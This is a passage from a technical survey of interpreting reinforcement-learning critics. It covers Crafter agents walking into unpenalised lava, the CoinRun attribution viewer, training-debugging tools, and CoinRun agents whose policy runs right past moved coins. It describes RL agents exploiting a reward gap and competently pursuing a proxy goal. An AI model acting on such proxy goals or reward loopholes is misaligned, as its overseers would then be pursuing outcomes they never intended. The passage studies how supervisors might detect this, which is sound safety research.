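The lack of a penalty for lava may have been an accident. In Hafner's code, lava sets the player's health to zero, and the reward follows the change in health, so a player with full health immediately loses 0.9, which is worse than dying slowly. Matthews and colleagues list the ways their rewrite differs from the original, but the list doesn't include lava.

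Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) had already noticed the problem from the way agents played. In *CrafterDojo*, they trained PPO agents in Craftax-Classic with the standard reward and saw that the agents became worse at surviving once they had unlocked all the achievements. They attributed this to the lack of further reward and added a penalty of 10 for dying. Of the 20,000 episodes they later recorded from two agents trained with the penalty, 13,800 lasted the full 10,000 steps, compared with only five of the 10,000 episodes Naderi and colleagues recorded. The penalty may not account for the whole difference, because Park and colleagues' agents had memory and one of them also earned rewards for gathering items.

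Even in the Crafter study, most of the evidence about lava comes from the agent's behaviour and the state of the game, which can be observed without a critic. Just before the agent stepped into lava, its food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2% of cases, and its health was still full in 57.2%. This fits an agent that ends the episode just before the health penalties begin.

The critic's estimate was negative in 71.84% of these final situations, which suggests how training could have produced the habit. Suppose the estimate for a thirsty agent beside lava is −0.05. Stepping in gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode, so there is no next value to add. The temporal-difference error is 0 − (−0.05) = +0.05, and PPO makes the step more likely. With an estimate of +0.05, the error would be −0.05 and PPO would make the step less likely.

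The 71.84% is weaker evidence than it looks. The critic's estimates were near zero for most of the later game, and Naderi and colleagues give no matching figure for late situations in which the agent stayed out of the lava. If most of those estimates were negative too, a negative value wouldn't distinguish the moments before a lava death. An accurate critic would also give a value close to zero to an agent about to step into lava, since the lava carries no penalty. Values below zero must come from the chance that the agent would do something else, or from errors in the estimate.

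In Crafter, a negative value is a prediction that the remaining penalties will outweigh the remaining rewards. Naderi and colleagues call situations with such values "depressed states" and compare the agent to people who have achieved everything they wanted. But the sign of a value depends on how the designer set up the rewards, so it isn't evidence that the agent likes or dislikes anything.

The researchers then trained a second agent for ten billion steps with a penalty of 2 for any death, including by lava. It stopped walking into lava and did much better at collecting diamonds and eating plants. In the example above, the temporal-difference error for stepping into lava becomes −2 + 0.05 = −1.95. An agent that dies slowly also receives the penalty, but a penalty 144 steps later counts for only 0.47. The agent therefore always gains by delaying death, and the extra time gives it a chance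 to find a diamond or wait for a plant to ripen.

The first agent did what its reward encouraged, like Murphy's footballer that touches the ball over and over, and it behaved differently once the reward was changed. The lava deaths are therefore not a case of goal misgeneralization.

### What the orderings can miss

These results come from one training run for each reward scheme, both with the same random seed. The narrow margins reported for the success rates, such as 94.92% to 96.27% for the diamond test, measure only how much results vary between episodes of one agent. Another run might produce a critic that relies less on the inventory, just as AlphaZero's four runs ended up with different replies to the Ruy Lopez.

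A failed ordering is also hard to interpret. The agent needs a wood pickaxe to mine stone, so by analogy with the diamond, stone should have a higher value when the agent has a wood pickaxe than when it doesn't. Naderi and colleagues found that the critic typically gives it a lower value, which they attribute to stone being so common that the effect of the inventory outweighs it. The agent collected stone in every logged episode from a billion steps onwards, so the cause can't be that it doesn't know how to get stone. The lower value may even be correct, because an agent that already has a wood pickaxe has usually collected the reward for making one and so has less reward still to come. In that case the mistake would be in the expected ordering, which assumes that a more useful situation always has a higher value.

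The method can find only what the experimenter thinks to test, as with the chess concepts in AlphaZero. Someone found the inventory effect by plotting the critic's values for a whole episode and wondering why they fell. If the critic had relied on something less visible, such as the time of day, nobody would have written an ordering to test it.

Naderi and colleagues argue that knowing what an agent values matters for safety. Their tests show that the critic had learned a lot about how the agent earns reward. But as with the two warehouse robots, the critic's estimates in training could be the same whether the policy was pursuing diamonds, any achievement it hadn't completed, or white shapes in grey rock.

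The tests also leave out the policy, since the researchers altered the situations only to see how the critic's estimates changed. They could test the policy with the same edits, for example by removing the iron pickaxe and checking whether the agent still tries to mine the diamond. If the agent went to make a new pickaxe, that would be better evidence that it pursues diamonds than any ranking of the critic's values.

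## The CoinRun viewer: tracing a value estimate to objects on the screen

The Crafter tests could check only the rules that Naderi and colleagues had thought to write down. In 2020, another team of researchers built a viewer for an agent that played a game called CoinRun. The viewer replays the agent's games and colours the parts of the screen that raised or lowered the agent's value estimate, so an observer doesn't have to choose in advance which objects to examine.

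### The game and its value estimate

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well agents handle levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are buzzsaws, enemies that walk back and forth, and chasms with lava at the bottom, all of them deadly. The level ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 steps. The only reward is a fixed amount for taking the coin. A program generates each level from a number, so there are practically endless new levels.

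The researchers trained their agent with PPO for about two billion steps. It receives one image of 64 by 64 pixels at a time and has no memory. Because a still image doesn't show movement, this version of the game draws two grey squares in the corner, whose shades give the character's horizontal and vertical speed. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a significantly harder later version without the squares. The agent's network outputs a probability for each of nine actions and a value estimate, which share every layer except the last.

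With only one reward in the game, the value estimate has a simple meaning. If the coin counts as 1, an agent that reaches it after T steps gets a return of γᵀ, and an agent that dies gets 0:

V = E[γᵀ if the agent gets the coin, 0 if it doesn't]

This is the probability of finishing the level, discounted for the time it will take. The researchers set γ at 0.999, so a coin that the agent is certain to reach in 50 steps gives a value of about 0.95, and so does a coin right in front of it that it has a 95% chance of reaching. The value alone therefore doesn't distinguish a longer route from a risk of failure. Still, it is easier to interpret than the Crafter critic's estimates, which fell whenever the agent completed an achievement. In CoinRun, a good estimate rises towards 1 as the agent nears the coin.

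### From a number to coloured objects

The viewer starts from the activity of the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. The third layer produces 32 numbers for each position in a grid over the image. The researchers chose it because they found the other layers much harder to interpret.

The next step is attribution, which divides up a network's output among the things that went into it, as Beylier and colleagues did with the pixels in Pong. The CoinRun researchers computed a share of the value estimate for every activation a in the layer:

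attribution of a = a × (average slope of V with respect to a)

The method averages the slope of the value estimate over ten versions of the layer, with all the activations scaled to 10% of their real size, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. The averaging matters when the estimate levels off as an activation grows. Suppose the estimate depends on a single activation, starts at 0.5, rises by 0.2 per unit, and stops rising at 0.9. If the activation is 4, the slope there is zero, so a method that used only that slope would give the activation no credit. The average slope between 0 and 4 is 0.1, and 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, which is the full rise from 0.5 to 0.9. In the real network, the credit given to all the activations adds up to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate for a layer of zeros.

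That still leaves 32 shares at every position, too many to look at. The researchers reduced them with non-negative matrix factorization, which finds a few recurring patterns, called features, and describes each list of 32 numbers as a mixture of them. They fitted the features to a few thousand frames of play. In one display with four features, the first responded to buzzsaws, the second to coins, the third to enemies moving left, and the fourth to both the agent and enemies moving right.

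The researchers labelled each feature by hand, after looking at the patches of real frames that produced its strongest responses. These patches may not be typical of what the feature responds to. One feature's strongest examples all contained buzzsaws, but it often responded to platforms without them.

Finally, the viewer assigns each feature a colour and draws that colour over the replay wherever the feature affects the value estimate. It shows two copies of the frame, one marking what raised the estimate and the other what lowered it, along with the action the agent took and playback controls.

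The colours don't always have the expected sign. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so a network that should add 2 percentage points to its value estimate there could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Someone looking at the second network might conclude that it treats walls as a danger, although both networks would give the same estimates.

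### Using surprise to find mistakes

Thousands of games contain too many frames to watch, so the researchers used PPO's advantage, a weighted sum of temporal-difference errors, to choose which ones to study. An unusually high or low advantage means that something unexpected happened or that the value estimate was wrong.

The agent failed about one level in 200, and the researchers could usually work out why. In one case, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent had no memory of the buzzsaw, drifted too far to the right and hit it. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, stepped off a box by accident and landed on an enemy. These hand-picked cases don't show how common each kind of failure is.

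They also found two errors in the value estimate, which they called hallucinations. In the first, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as if it were a coin. In the second, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% for a single step because the network responded to the character, which was crouching and coloured grey-blue against a mottled background, as if it were a buzzsaw. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but the viewer traced most of the drop to the character.

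The search picks out such frames because a brief jump in the value estimate makes the agent appear to have done something badly when nothing had happened. If the estimate went from 95% to 98% and back, the temporal-difference error was about +0.029 on the way up and −0.031 on the way down. The two nearly cancel in PPO's weighted sum at the step before the jump, but only the −0.031 remains at the step of the jump.

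Neither error lasted long enough to change the agent's behaviour, so a reward curve or a record of its moves would not have revealed either one. A graph of the value estimate would have shown the jump but not the yellow-brown shape that caused it.

### Deleting a feature from the network

Attribution is a calculation about the network, and it could be wrong about what the agent relies on. To check, the researchers edited the network so that later layers could no longer receive a given feature. If v is the feature's pattern, the edit replaces each list of activations a with

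a′ = a − ((a·v)/(v·v)) v

which removes the part of a that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. They then ran each edited agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what killed it.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the feature for enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
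| Original, in a game with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Deleting the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw deaths about 34 times as common and left other kinds of death almost unchanged. The second edit was slightly less specific, since deaths from enemies moving right also rose, though this may be because enemies can change direction. Both edits changed the agent's behavior, which the researchers did not examine in the Crafter tests. They had found the features by tracing the value estimate, but the policy also used them. This is less surprising in this network than it would be in others, because the policy and the critic share the edited layer.

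The last row limits what the viewer can show. If the buzzsaw feature were the agent's only way of detecting buzzsaws, deleting it should have done as much harm as making buzzsaws invisible. Deleting it caused a rise of 12.39 percentage points, about 39% of the 31.83-point rise from making buzzsaws invisible. Repeated editing reached only about 50% before it began to damage the agent's other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. A coloured buzzsaw is good evidence that the agent is responding to it, but the absence of colour is weak evidence that it isn't.

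### Why the number of levels mattered

The agent trained on newly generated levels throughout. The researchers trained another agent repeatedly on the same 100 levels, and its features were much harder to interpret. Its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, which suggested that it had memorised how many steps were left, and its features picked out irrelevant background objects.

They then trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers separately judged eight features of each agent without knowing how many levels it had trained on. They counted a feature as readable if it consistently focused on the same kind of object and its effect on the value estimate made sense. The table shows the average results.

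| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged readable | Range of the four judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

All of these agents completed more than 99% of their training levels. The agents with the least readable features did slightly better on those levels than the others, so training reward did not show that their features were less readable.

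The researchers proposed the diversity hypothesis, that readable features tend to arise if and only if training is varied enough at the level of detail in question. Varied training requires a network to learn features that work in new situations, which tend to correspond to things people recognise, whereas without variety it can rely on memorised details that make no sense to people. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but has only a few textures and rules, and the readable features were indeed about objects.

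The researchers called the hypothesis "highly unproven" and the results mainly illustrative. The judgments were subjective. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5% of the features readable and the other 8.75%. The judges could also use the smoothness of an agent's value graph to guess roughly how many levels it had trained on. They stopped collecting judgments once the trend seemed clear to them, which could have exaggerated it.

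Work on language models supports part of the reasoning. *Facts in Stats* (2025) trained models on data with little variety, froze everything but the last layer, and retrained that layer on varied data. Performance improved only marginally, so the original data had damaged the features in the frozen layers. However, the experiment tested how well features generalise and did not assess whether people could interpret them.

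### Watching an agent early, or in a narrow world

The CoinRun comparison used finished agents, so it doesn't show when in a training run features become readable. The hypothesis gives some reason to expect that they won't be readable early on, because an agent that has met few situations has had little pressure to tell coins from yellow-brown scenery. If a supervisor finds no coin feature at an early checkpoint, the agent may not be responding to coins yet, or it may be responding to them in a way the viewer can't separate out. The features would also need refitting and relabelling by hand at each checkpoint, since a pattern's meaning could change as the weights change.

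Narrow environments pose a different difficulty, because even long training may not produce readable features. The agents trained on 100 levels scored almost perfectly, and a critic that has memorised the time to the coin makes few errors on those levels, so a search for surprising steps would find little. Testing on new levels reveals the problem, since the agents failed about 37% of them. A supervisor who can generate new situations should probably test the agent on them before trying to interpret it. The researchers left open whether unreadable features could themselves be a sign that an agent will generalise badly.

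CoinRun's levels varied in layout, but the coin was always at the far right, so training gave the agent no reason to prefer "reach the coin" to "run right". In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) separated the two goals by moving the coin.

### Tools for following the training itself

The CoinRun viewer is used to explain a trained agent, whereas most tools developers use cover a whole training run and are meant for finding out why it is going badly.

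*DQNViz*, by Wang, Gou and colleagues, follows a Q-learning agent as it learns Breakout. Line charts and stacked area charts give an overview of training, and an expert can open individual games, which appear as strips of moves and points. The moves are stored as digits, so the expert can search them like text, for example to find where the agent goes right and then left at least five times in a row. The tool revealed agents stuck in such loops, and random exploratory moves that interrupted a deliberate move and lost the agent a life.

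Wang and colleagues used this to replace the fixed 5% rate of random moves with a rule that detected repeating patterns. Over 25,000 steps, the average score rose from 4,199 to 4,899, while the number of random moves fell from 1,269 to 503. A fixed 2% rate made about as many random moves (492) but scored only 3,781. The gain therefore came from the timing of the random moves.

Saldanha, Praggastis and colleagues (2019), in *ReLVis*, objected that DQNViz was limited to one game with few possible actions. Their tool, for data scientists comparing many runs, draws each episode as a small curve and arranges the curves by reward and training time. In a pendulum-balancing task, the curves and videos showed that agents first learned to get the pendulum upright with two swings and only later with one. A two-legged walking robot learned a good gait but kept losing it late in training.

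Other tools, such as Vizarel, start from the agent's prediction errors. *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider, 2020) describes how Vizarel lets a researcher load and run a saved checkpoint. The tool draws the agent's stored experiences as a map of dots, sized by temporal-difference error, and hovering over a dot shows the image from that moment. This resembles the CoinRun team's search for surprising steps, but the researcher has to guess which object in the image caused the error.

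Small errors can also be misleading. In *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and Gill (2026) trained four versions of a controller to steady a simulated spacecraft. They plotted the errors by state and surfaces showing how the critic's and the policy's losses change with their weights. The errors fell during training in the two versions with the most stabilising techniques, yet all four controllers failed, with their motors pushed close to the limit. Liu and colleagues blame the shape of the policy's loss surface, an explanation that is hard to assess without a successful controller to compare. But the failures show that a critic can become more consistent while the policy remains useless.

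*RLInspect* (Kalra, Singh and Jose, 2024) shows several signals side by side: the states the agent visited, how evenly its Q-values spread over the actions, the size of the training updates and the variability of reward. In a run on a pole-balancing task, the agent's choices became less decisive from about episode 650. Kalra and colleagues link this to updates that shrank almost to zero, but those updates occurred in episodes 666 to 672, so they can't have started the problem.

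Almost all of these tools are designed for experts. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one exception, PolicyExplainer, which answers "why?", "why not?" and "when?" questions about an agent's actions by pointing to features of the situation. It works only if the user already understands those features.

The newest tools monitor the training of language models. *UNIPO* (Cho, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026), designed for students and for practitioners choosing an algorithm, draws a whole run as a set of rings, one per metric. Clicking on a step opens the model's answers, with the words that training is about to make more likely highlighted in green and those it will make less likely in pink. In one step, every answer to an easy sum was correct and earned the full reward, but the words stayed white because the algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer with the others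 in its group and learns nothing when all are equally good. Cho and colleagues illustrate the tool with invented users and report no test with real ones.

*LEGO-RL* (2026) presents a dashboard for people who train coding agents. A grid shows one cell per task, coloured by how often the agent solves it, and the dashboard counts the tasks that improved or got worse. It also shows the full transcript of each attempt next to its reward, so an operator can trace a suspicious curve to what the agent did. The dashboard separates agent failures from equipment failures. In one run, 94.1% of 34,816 attempts finished and could be used for learning, and the system excluded timeouts and set-up failures from training.

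GRPO has no critic and uses the average reward of a group of responses in place of the critic's prediction. An operator who trains a language model this way has no value estimate to trace and has to rely on the transcripts and rewards.

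## The CoinRun agent whose critic and policy pursued different things

In every level the CoinRun agent had played, the coin lay at the far right beside a wall. The CoinRun viewer showed coins raising the agent's value estimate, so an observer could easily conclude that the agent was trying to reach coins. In the version of their study published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2022, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin and then examined the agent's critic and policy separately. They found that the two had learned different substitutes for the coin.

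### Moving the coin

The researchers trained their agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels of the later, harder version of the game. In the test levels, they put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent still handled the enemies and obstacles competently, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a crude script that only moved right and jumped at random. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's extra 3.63 percentage points could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent never stopped jumping against the right-hand wall, although the coin was visible behind it.

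Langosco and colleagues similarly compared their agents with a policy that treats the coin as invisible. The agents missed the coin less often than that policy would have, so they may have responded to it a little. In a forum post, the team also reported testing the agent that the CoinRun viewer was built to explain. That agent ignored moved coins too, unless it happened to run into one.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

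Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as what happens when an agent trained on a reward function R earns little reward out of distribution because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward function, R′. If the CoinRun agent had fallen into the first chasm when the coin was moved, that would have been a capability failure. The difference matters for safety because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that has stopped working.

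To make "appears to pursue" precise, the researchers compare two explanations of a recorded path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d

A device is a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action without pursuing a goal. The η terms represent how plausible each goal or device was beforehand. The agent counts as misgeneralizing if its reward is low and the first probability is, on average, higher than the second.

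The researchers checked the definition on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. When the goal moved and the path still led efficiently to its old position, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-seeker had produced the path. The probability was 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it happened on a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds, so for CoinRun they had to watch the agent, propose a goal and then test it.

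*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term more broadly, to include systems trained without reinforcement learning. The system must be able to do the intended task in the new setting, at least after a little tuning, while its behaviour fits some other goal. It doesn't have to represent that goal internally or "desire" anything.

One of their examples shows that the proxy goal need not match the true one perfectly in training. An agent earned reward for apples and lost reward when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact. In training, episodes lasted 25 steps and monsters were nearly always around, so collecting shields was useful. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then went on collecting shields instead of apples, although it had been rewarded for apples and never for shields.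 An agent trained on 100-step episodes, some of which included stretches without monsters, didn't have this problem.

### How many moved coins it takes

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. One reader of an early version of their chart estimated that randomizing 2% of levels had cut the failure rate to a third.

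The share of levels that must be changed varies between games, so 2% is not a general rule. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes three maze games in which a mouse could learn a proxy goal. When the cheese usually sat on a dish, moving it off the dish in 1% of levels was enough to prevent this. When the cheese usually sat in the top left corner, it had to be elsewhere in about 10% of levels. A third game, in which the mouse collected keys to open chests, also needed about 10%.

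They also proved that a small share of levels where the proxy fails may be too few. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the proxy fails in 1% of levels. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01 of its average return, so if training stops once the policy is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may stop at that policy. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

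### What the critic responded to

Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and averaged its value estimates for each group. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage, though a critic that had learned to associate coins with reward should have given higher estimates when one was visible. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, with or without a coin.

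The critic clearly overvalues a bare end wall. The agent can earn nothing there without going back for the coin, which it doesn't do, so the true value is close to zero. The critic's indifference to coins earlier in the level is harder to judge. Because this policy runs past coins, a coin in view is worth less to it than to an agent that would go and get it, but it is still worth something because the agent picks up many coins by accident. The averages could also hide individual images in which the coin did affect the critic's estimate.

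The researchers then mapped how strongly each pixel affected the estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. As with the viewer's colours, the direction of the effect was often hard to interpret, so they relied only on its strength.

### Through the wall

These results suggest that the agent's goal is to reach the end wall. Its behaviour in the ordinary test levels fits that goal, but it also fits an agent that just goes right. To tell these explanations apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through.

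In a typical episode, the value estimate peaked at around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. If the policy had the goal that the critic's estimates suggested, the agent should have stayed there or come back after passing through the wall. Instead, it kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

Someone who had read only the critic would therefore have misidentified the policy's goal and predicted, wrongly every time, that the agent would stay at the wall. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the moved coin as its example of goal misgeneralization and describes the agent as going to the coin's original location. This description fits the ordinary test levels, but the agent's behavior at the permeable wall suggests that the policy had learned to move in a direction rather than to a particular place.

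Passing through the wall is weaker evidence that the policy and critic disagreed than failing to return is. When the critic gave a high estimate just left of the wall in training, the coin was a move or two away, and the agent had to keep going right to get it. A policy that fully agreed with the critic might therefore also have taken the first step into the wall.

The critic's estimate dropped beyond the wall, however. If it was 0.95 at the wall and 0.40 on the far side, with no reward in between and γ at 0.999, the temporal-difference error would be 0.999 × 0.40 − 0.95, or about −0.55. During training, PPO would have made the move past the wall less likely. But this agent had finished training, and a trained PPO agent acts without its critic, so the drop did not affect its behavior.

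### Why the two can come apart

The policy learns very little from the critic about why a situation is good. PPO gives the policy the critic's estimates only as a single number for each action, the advantage. If the estimate rises from 0.900 to 0.902 when the agent steps right, the temporal-difference error is about +0.001, so PPO makes "right" slightly more likely in similar images.

The estimate may have risen because the wall was closer, the coin was closer, or something in the background indicated that few steps were left. The policy gets the same +0.001 in every case and has to learn for itself which moves go with which images. When going right is nearly always correct, the policy can easily learn to go right.

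Predicting reward and choosing actions also require different information. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two levels of Ninja, another game from the same collection as the later version of CoinRun. Both levels start with the same arrangement of platform and bombs, and the best first move is to go right. But a PPO agent needed 24 steps to finish the first level and 50 to finish the second. With a reward of 10 at the end and γ at 0.999, the starting positions are worth 9.76 and 9.51. The critic can predict both values by learning that a black background means a short level and a blue one means a long level, but the background is irrelevant to choosing the action.

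*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the gap between critic and policy is even wider. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and earns reward for accepting good ones and rejecting defective ones. Accepting a defective part ends the episode. The critic needs to know how many parts are left, while the policy needs to know whether the current part is defective. An agent with only the information that an ideal critic would keep couldn't tell good parts from bad, so it would do best to reject everything.

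Garcin and colleagues then trained PPO agents with separate actor and critic networks on the collection that includes CoinRun. Compared with a shared network, the critic's internal activity carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's carried 20% less. The actor's activity carried 23% more information about which action the agent had just taken, and the critic's carried 48% less.

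Langosco's agents used a shared network that split into actor and critic parts only near the end, so those percentages do not apply to them directly. Sharing layers does not remove the conflict. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the actor and critic may benefit from different features, so the shared layers can become good at predicting returns but poor at supporting decisions.

The critic and policy still influence each other. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) examines how errors in the critic can bias the policy's updates and how the critic's prediction targets drift as the policy changes. Even so, the two can respond to different things, especially in situations absent from training.

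### How accurately critics predict returns

Any use of a critic's estimates assumes that they are roughly correct, and early evidence was discouraging. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues trained simulated robots with PPO and a related method, then tested the critics on situations held out from training. The critics' estimates were close to their training targets, but the critic for a two-legged walker was off by about 50% when compared with the returns the agent actually earned.

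Both results can be true because those targets are partly based on the critic's own earlier estimates. Suppose the true value of a situation is 100 and the critic's old estimate was 50. If the next few rewards are slightly better than expected, the new target might be 52. A new estimate of 51 is then within 2% of the target but 49% below the true value. For the same reason, the value loss on a training dashboard can be low even when the critic's estimates are far from the true values.

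Even these critics were useful. Agents trained without one earned almost ten times less reward, presumably because a critic can badly misestimate the size of the returns and still help distinguish better actions from worse ones.

Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, report that critics still get stuck in poor solutions and struggle to fit the actual returns. They searched for better critics among slightly altered copies of the existing one, and their agents earned higher returns.

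Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) argue in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* that the true value often grows much faster during training than the critic's predictions. With more critic updates in each round, vanilla policy gradient, a simpler and older method without PPO's limit on policy changes, matched or beat PPO on all the standard simulated-robot tasks. So if a supervisor takes a value estimate from a checkpoint saved during rapid improvement, it may reflect an earlier, weaker policy.

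Better training of this kind would not have solved the CoinRun problem. A critic that predicted returns perfectly in every training level could still give a high value to an end wall without a coin, because no training level had one.

### Objections to the evidence

The team's first evidence about the critic came from their forum post, where they applied the viewer's attribution tools to levels with moved coins and found that the coin generally no longer raised its estimate. A commenter pointed out that the viewer's agent had trained on the original CoinRun, whereas the modified levels came from the later version, which lacks the grey speed squares. The images therefore differed more from the agent's training levels than the team had realised, and the missing squares could account for some of the change.

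The commenter also noted that the team had used the moved-coin levels both to select the features and to measure their effects. A coin feature could still have affected the estimate without being selected. The 950-image and permeable-wall tests avoid both problems because they used the later version throughout and did not depend on finding features. The commenter still agreed that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level.

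"Move right" is only one description of what the policy had learned. Langosco and colleagues also considered that it had learned to move towards a tall wall that faces left, but the result with the permeable wall is evidence against this. The 114 cases fit "get as far as possible from the start" as well as they fit "move right". They also fit a policy that had never learned to stop, because every training level ended when the agent reached the coin. Shah and colleagues accept that several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour. Telling them apart requires new situations in which they lead to different actions, such as the choices between objects in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*.

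A natural description of an agent's preference can be wrong. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents seemed to prefer objects of a particular shape, but further tests suggested that the preference came from an arbitrary choice of which colour channel of the image the agent used to detect the goal. The random seed could also change an agent's behaviour out of distribution without changing its performance in ordinary tests.

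### What the training levels could have revealed

As with the two warehouse robots, a supervisor who saw only training levels could not have told from the agent's success rate whether it was pursuing the coin or going right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels non-distinguishing because every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true one, so training never discourages the proxy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in other environments.

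Langosco's pixel maps would have provided one warning, since in the training levels too they showed the critic giving great weight to the end wall and only occasionally to the coin. However, they were evidence only about the critic, not the policy. The CoinRun viewer showed coins raising the critic's value estimate, which would have reassured observers about an agent that later ignored moved coins.

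The levels offered a better clue, because the coin was always at the wall. A supervisor who listed what always accompanied the reward would have noticed this and could have moved the coin to test the agent. The test takes few levels, since an agent like Armstrong's, which got the coin 59% of the time, would miss about eight coins in 20 levels. The supervisor would need the right-moving script for comparison, because otherwise the 12 coins the agent did get might look like evidence that it was pursuing coins.

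Even if a few training levels do separate the goals, the failure can still be hard to see in the average reward, as it would be if the coin were moved in only 1% of levels. A supervisor who knows which levels those are can record their rewards separately. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a way to find them automatically. Their method trains the agent more on levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. In the game with cheese in the corner, this worked with 1% of levels changed, while ordinary training needed about 10%.

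However, the best possible return is usually unknown. When the researchers estimated it from the agent's own best score on each level, one version of the method did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. When no training level separated the goals, the method helped only if it could edit levels to create some that did.

Armstrong and colleagues used human judgement instead. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward. A proprietary algorithm then produced two candidate reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin, and an image illustrating each. A person only had to choose one of the images. After further training on the chosen reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels.

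An agent can also change its own situation during training, so that a proxy goal that had been working suddenly fails. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in one continuous run to chop trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. Reward rose as the agent got better at chopping. Then the agent cut down nearly every tree, and reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When tested, the policy from around the start of the collapse still went for trees when only one to three remained. Running the same tests on checkpoints from when reward was still rising might have given a supervisor some warning.

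## Blackjack and taxi agents: what Q-values leave out about intention

The CoinRun agent's value estimates were a poor guide to its behaviour because its critic and its policy had learned different things. A Q-learning agent has no such split, because its Q-values determine what it does next. But a Q-value compresses a whole predicted future into one total. Yau, Russell and Hadfield argued in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) that different futures can have the same total, so the Q-value alone doesn't show which one the agent expects. They proposed recording the missing information during training, and tested the idea on agents that played blackjack, balanced a pole and drove a simulated taxi.

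### Two routes with the same value

Their argument relies on a two-move game without discounting (γ = 1). Each move is up or down. The first move earns no reward, and the second ends the game.

| First move | Second move | Ending | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | A | 2 |
| Up | Down | B | 1 |
| Down | Up | C | 1 |
| Down | Down | D | 2 |

At the start, a well-trained agent has a Q-value of 2 for moving up, because it can go on to A, and a Q-value of 2 for moving down, because it can go on to D. The value of the starting position is also 2, so you can't tell from that number alone which ending the agent will reach.

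Longer games make the problem worse. If the game had one extra, compulsory move before the start, that move's Q-value would also be 2. That value could have come from A, from D or from a mixture of both over the course of training.

Yau and colleagues concluded that when a task has several optimal policies, no method can work out from the finished Q-values which future the agent expects, so the training process has to record it.

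### The belief map

Their record is a table called a belief map. For each situation s and action a, the map H(s,a) has an entry for every combination of situation and action in the task. The entry estimates how many times the agent will pass through that combination after taking a in s, with later visits counting for less. The training process updates the map at the same moment as the Q-value:

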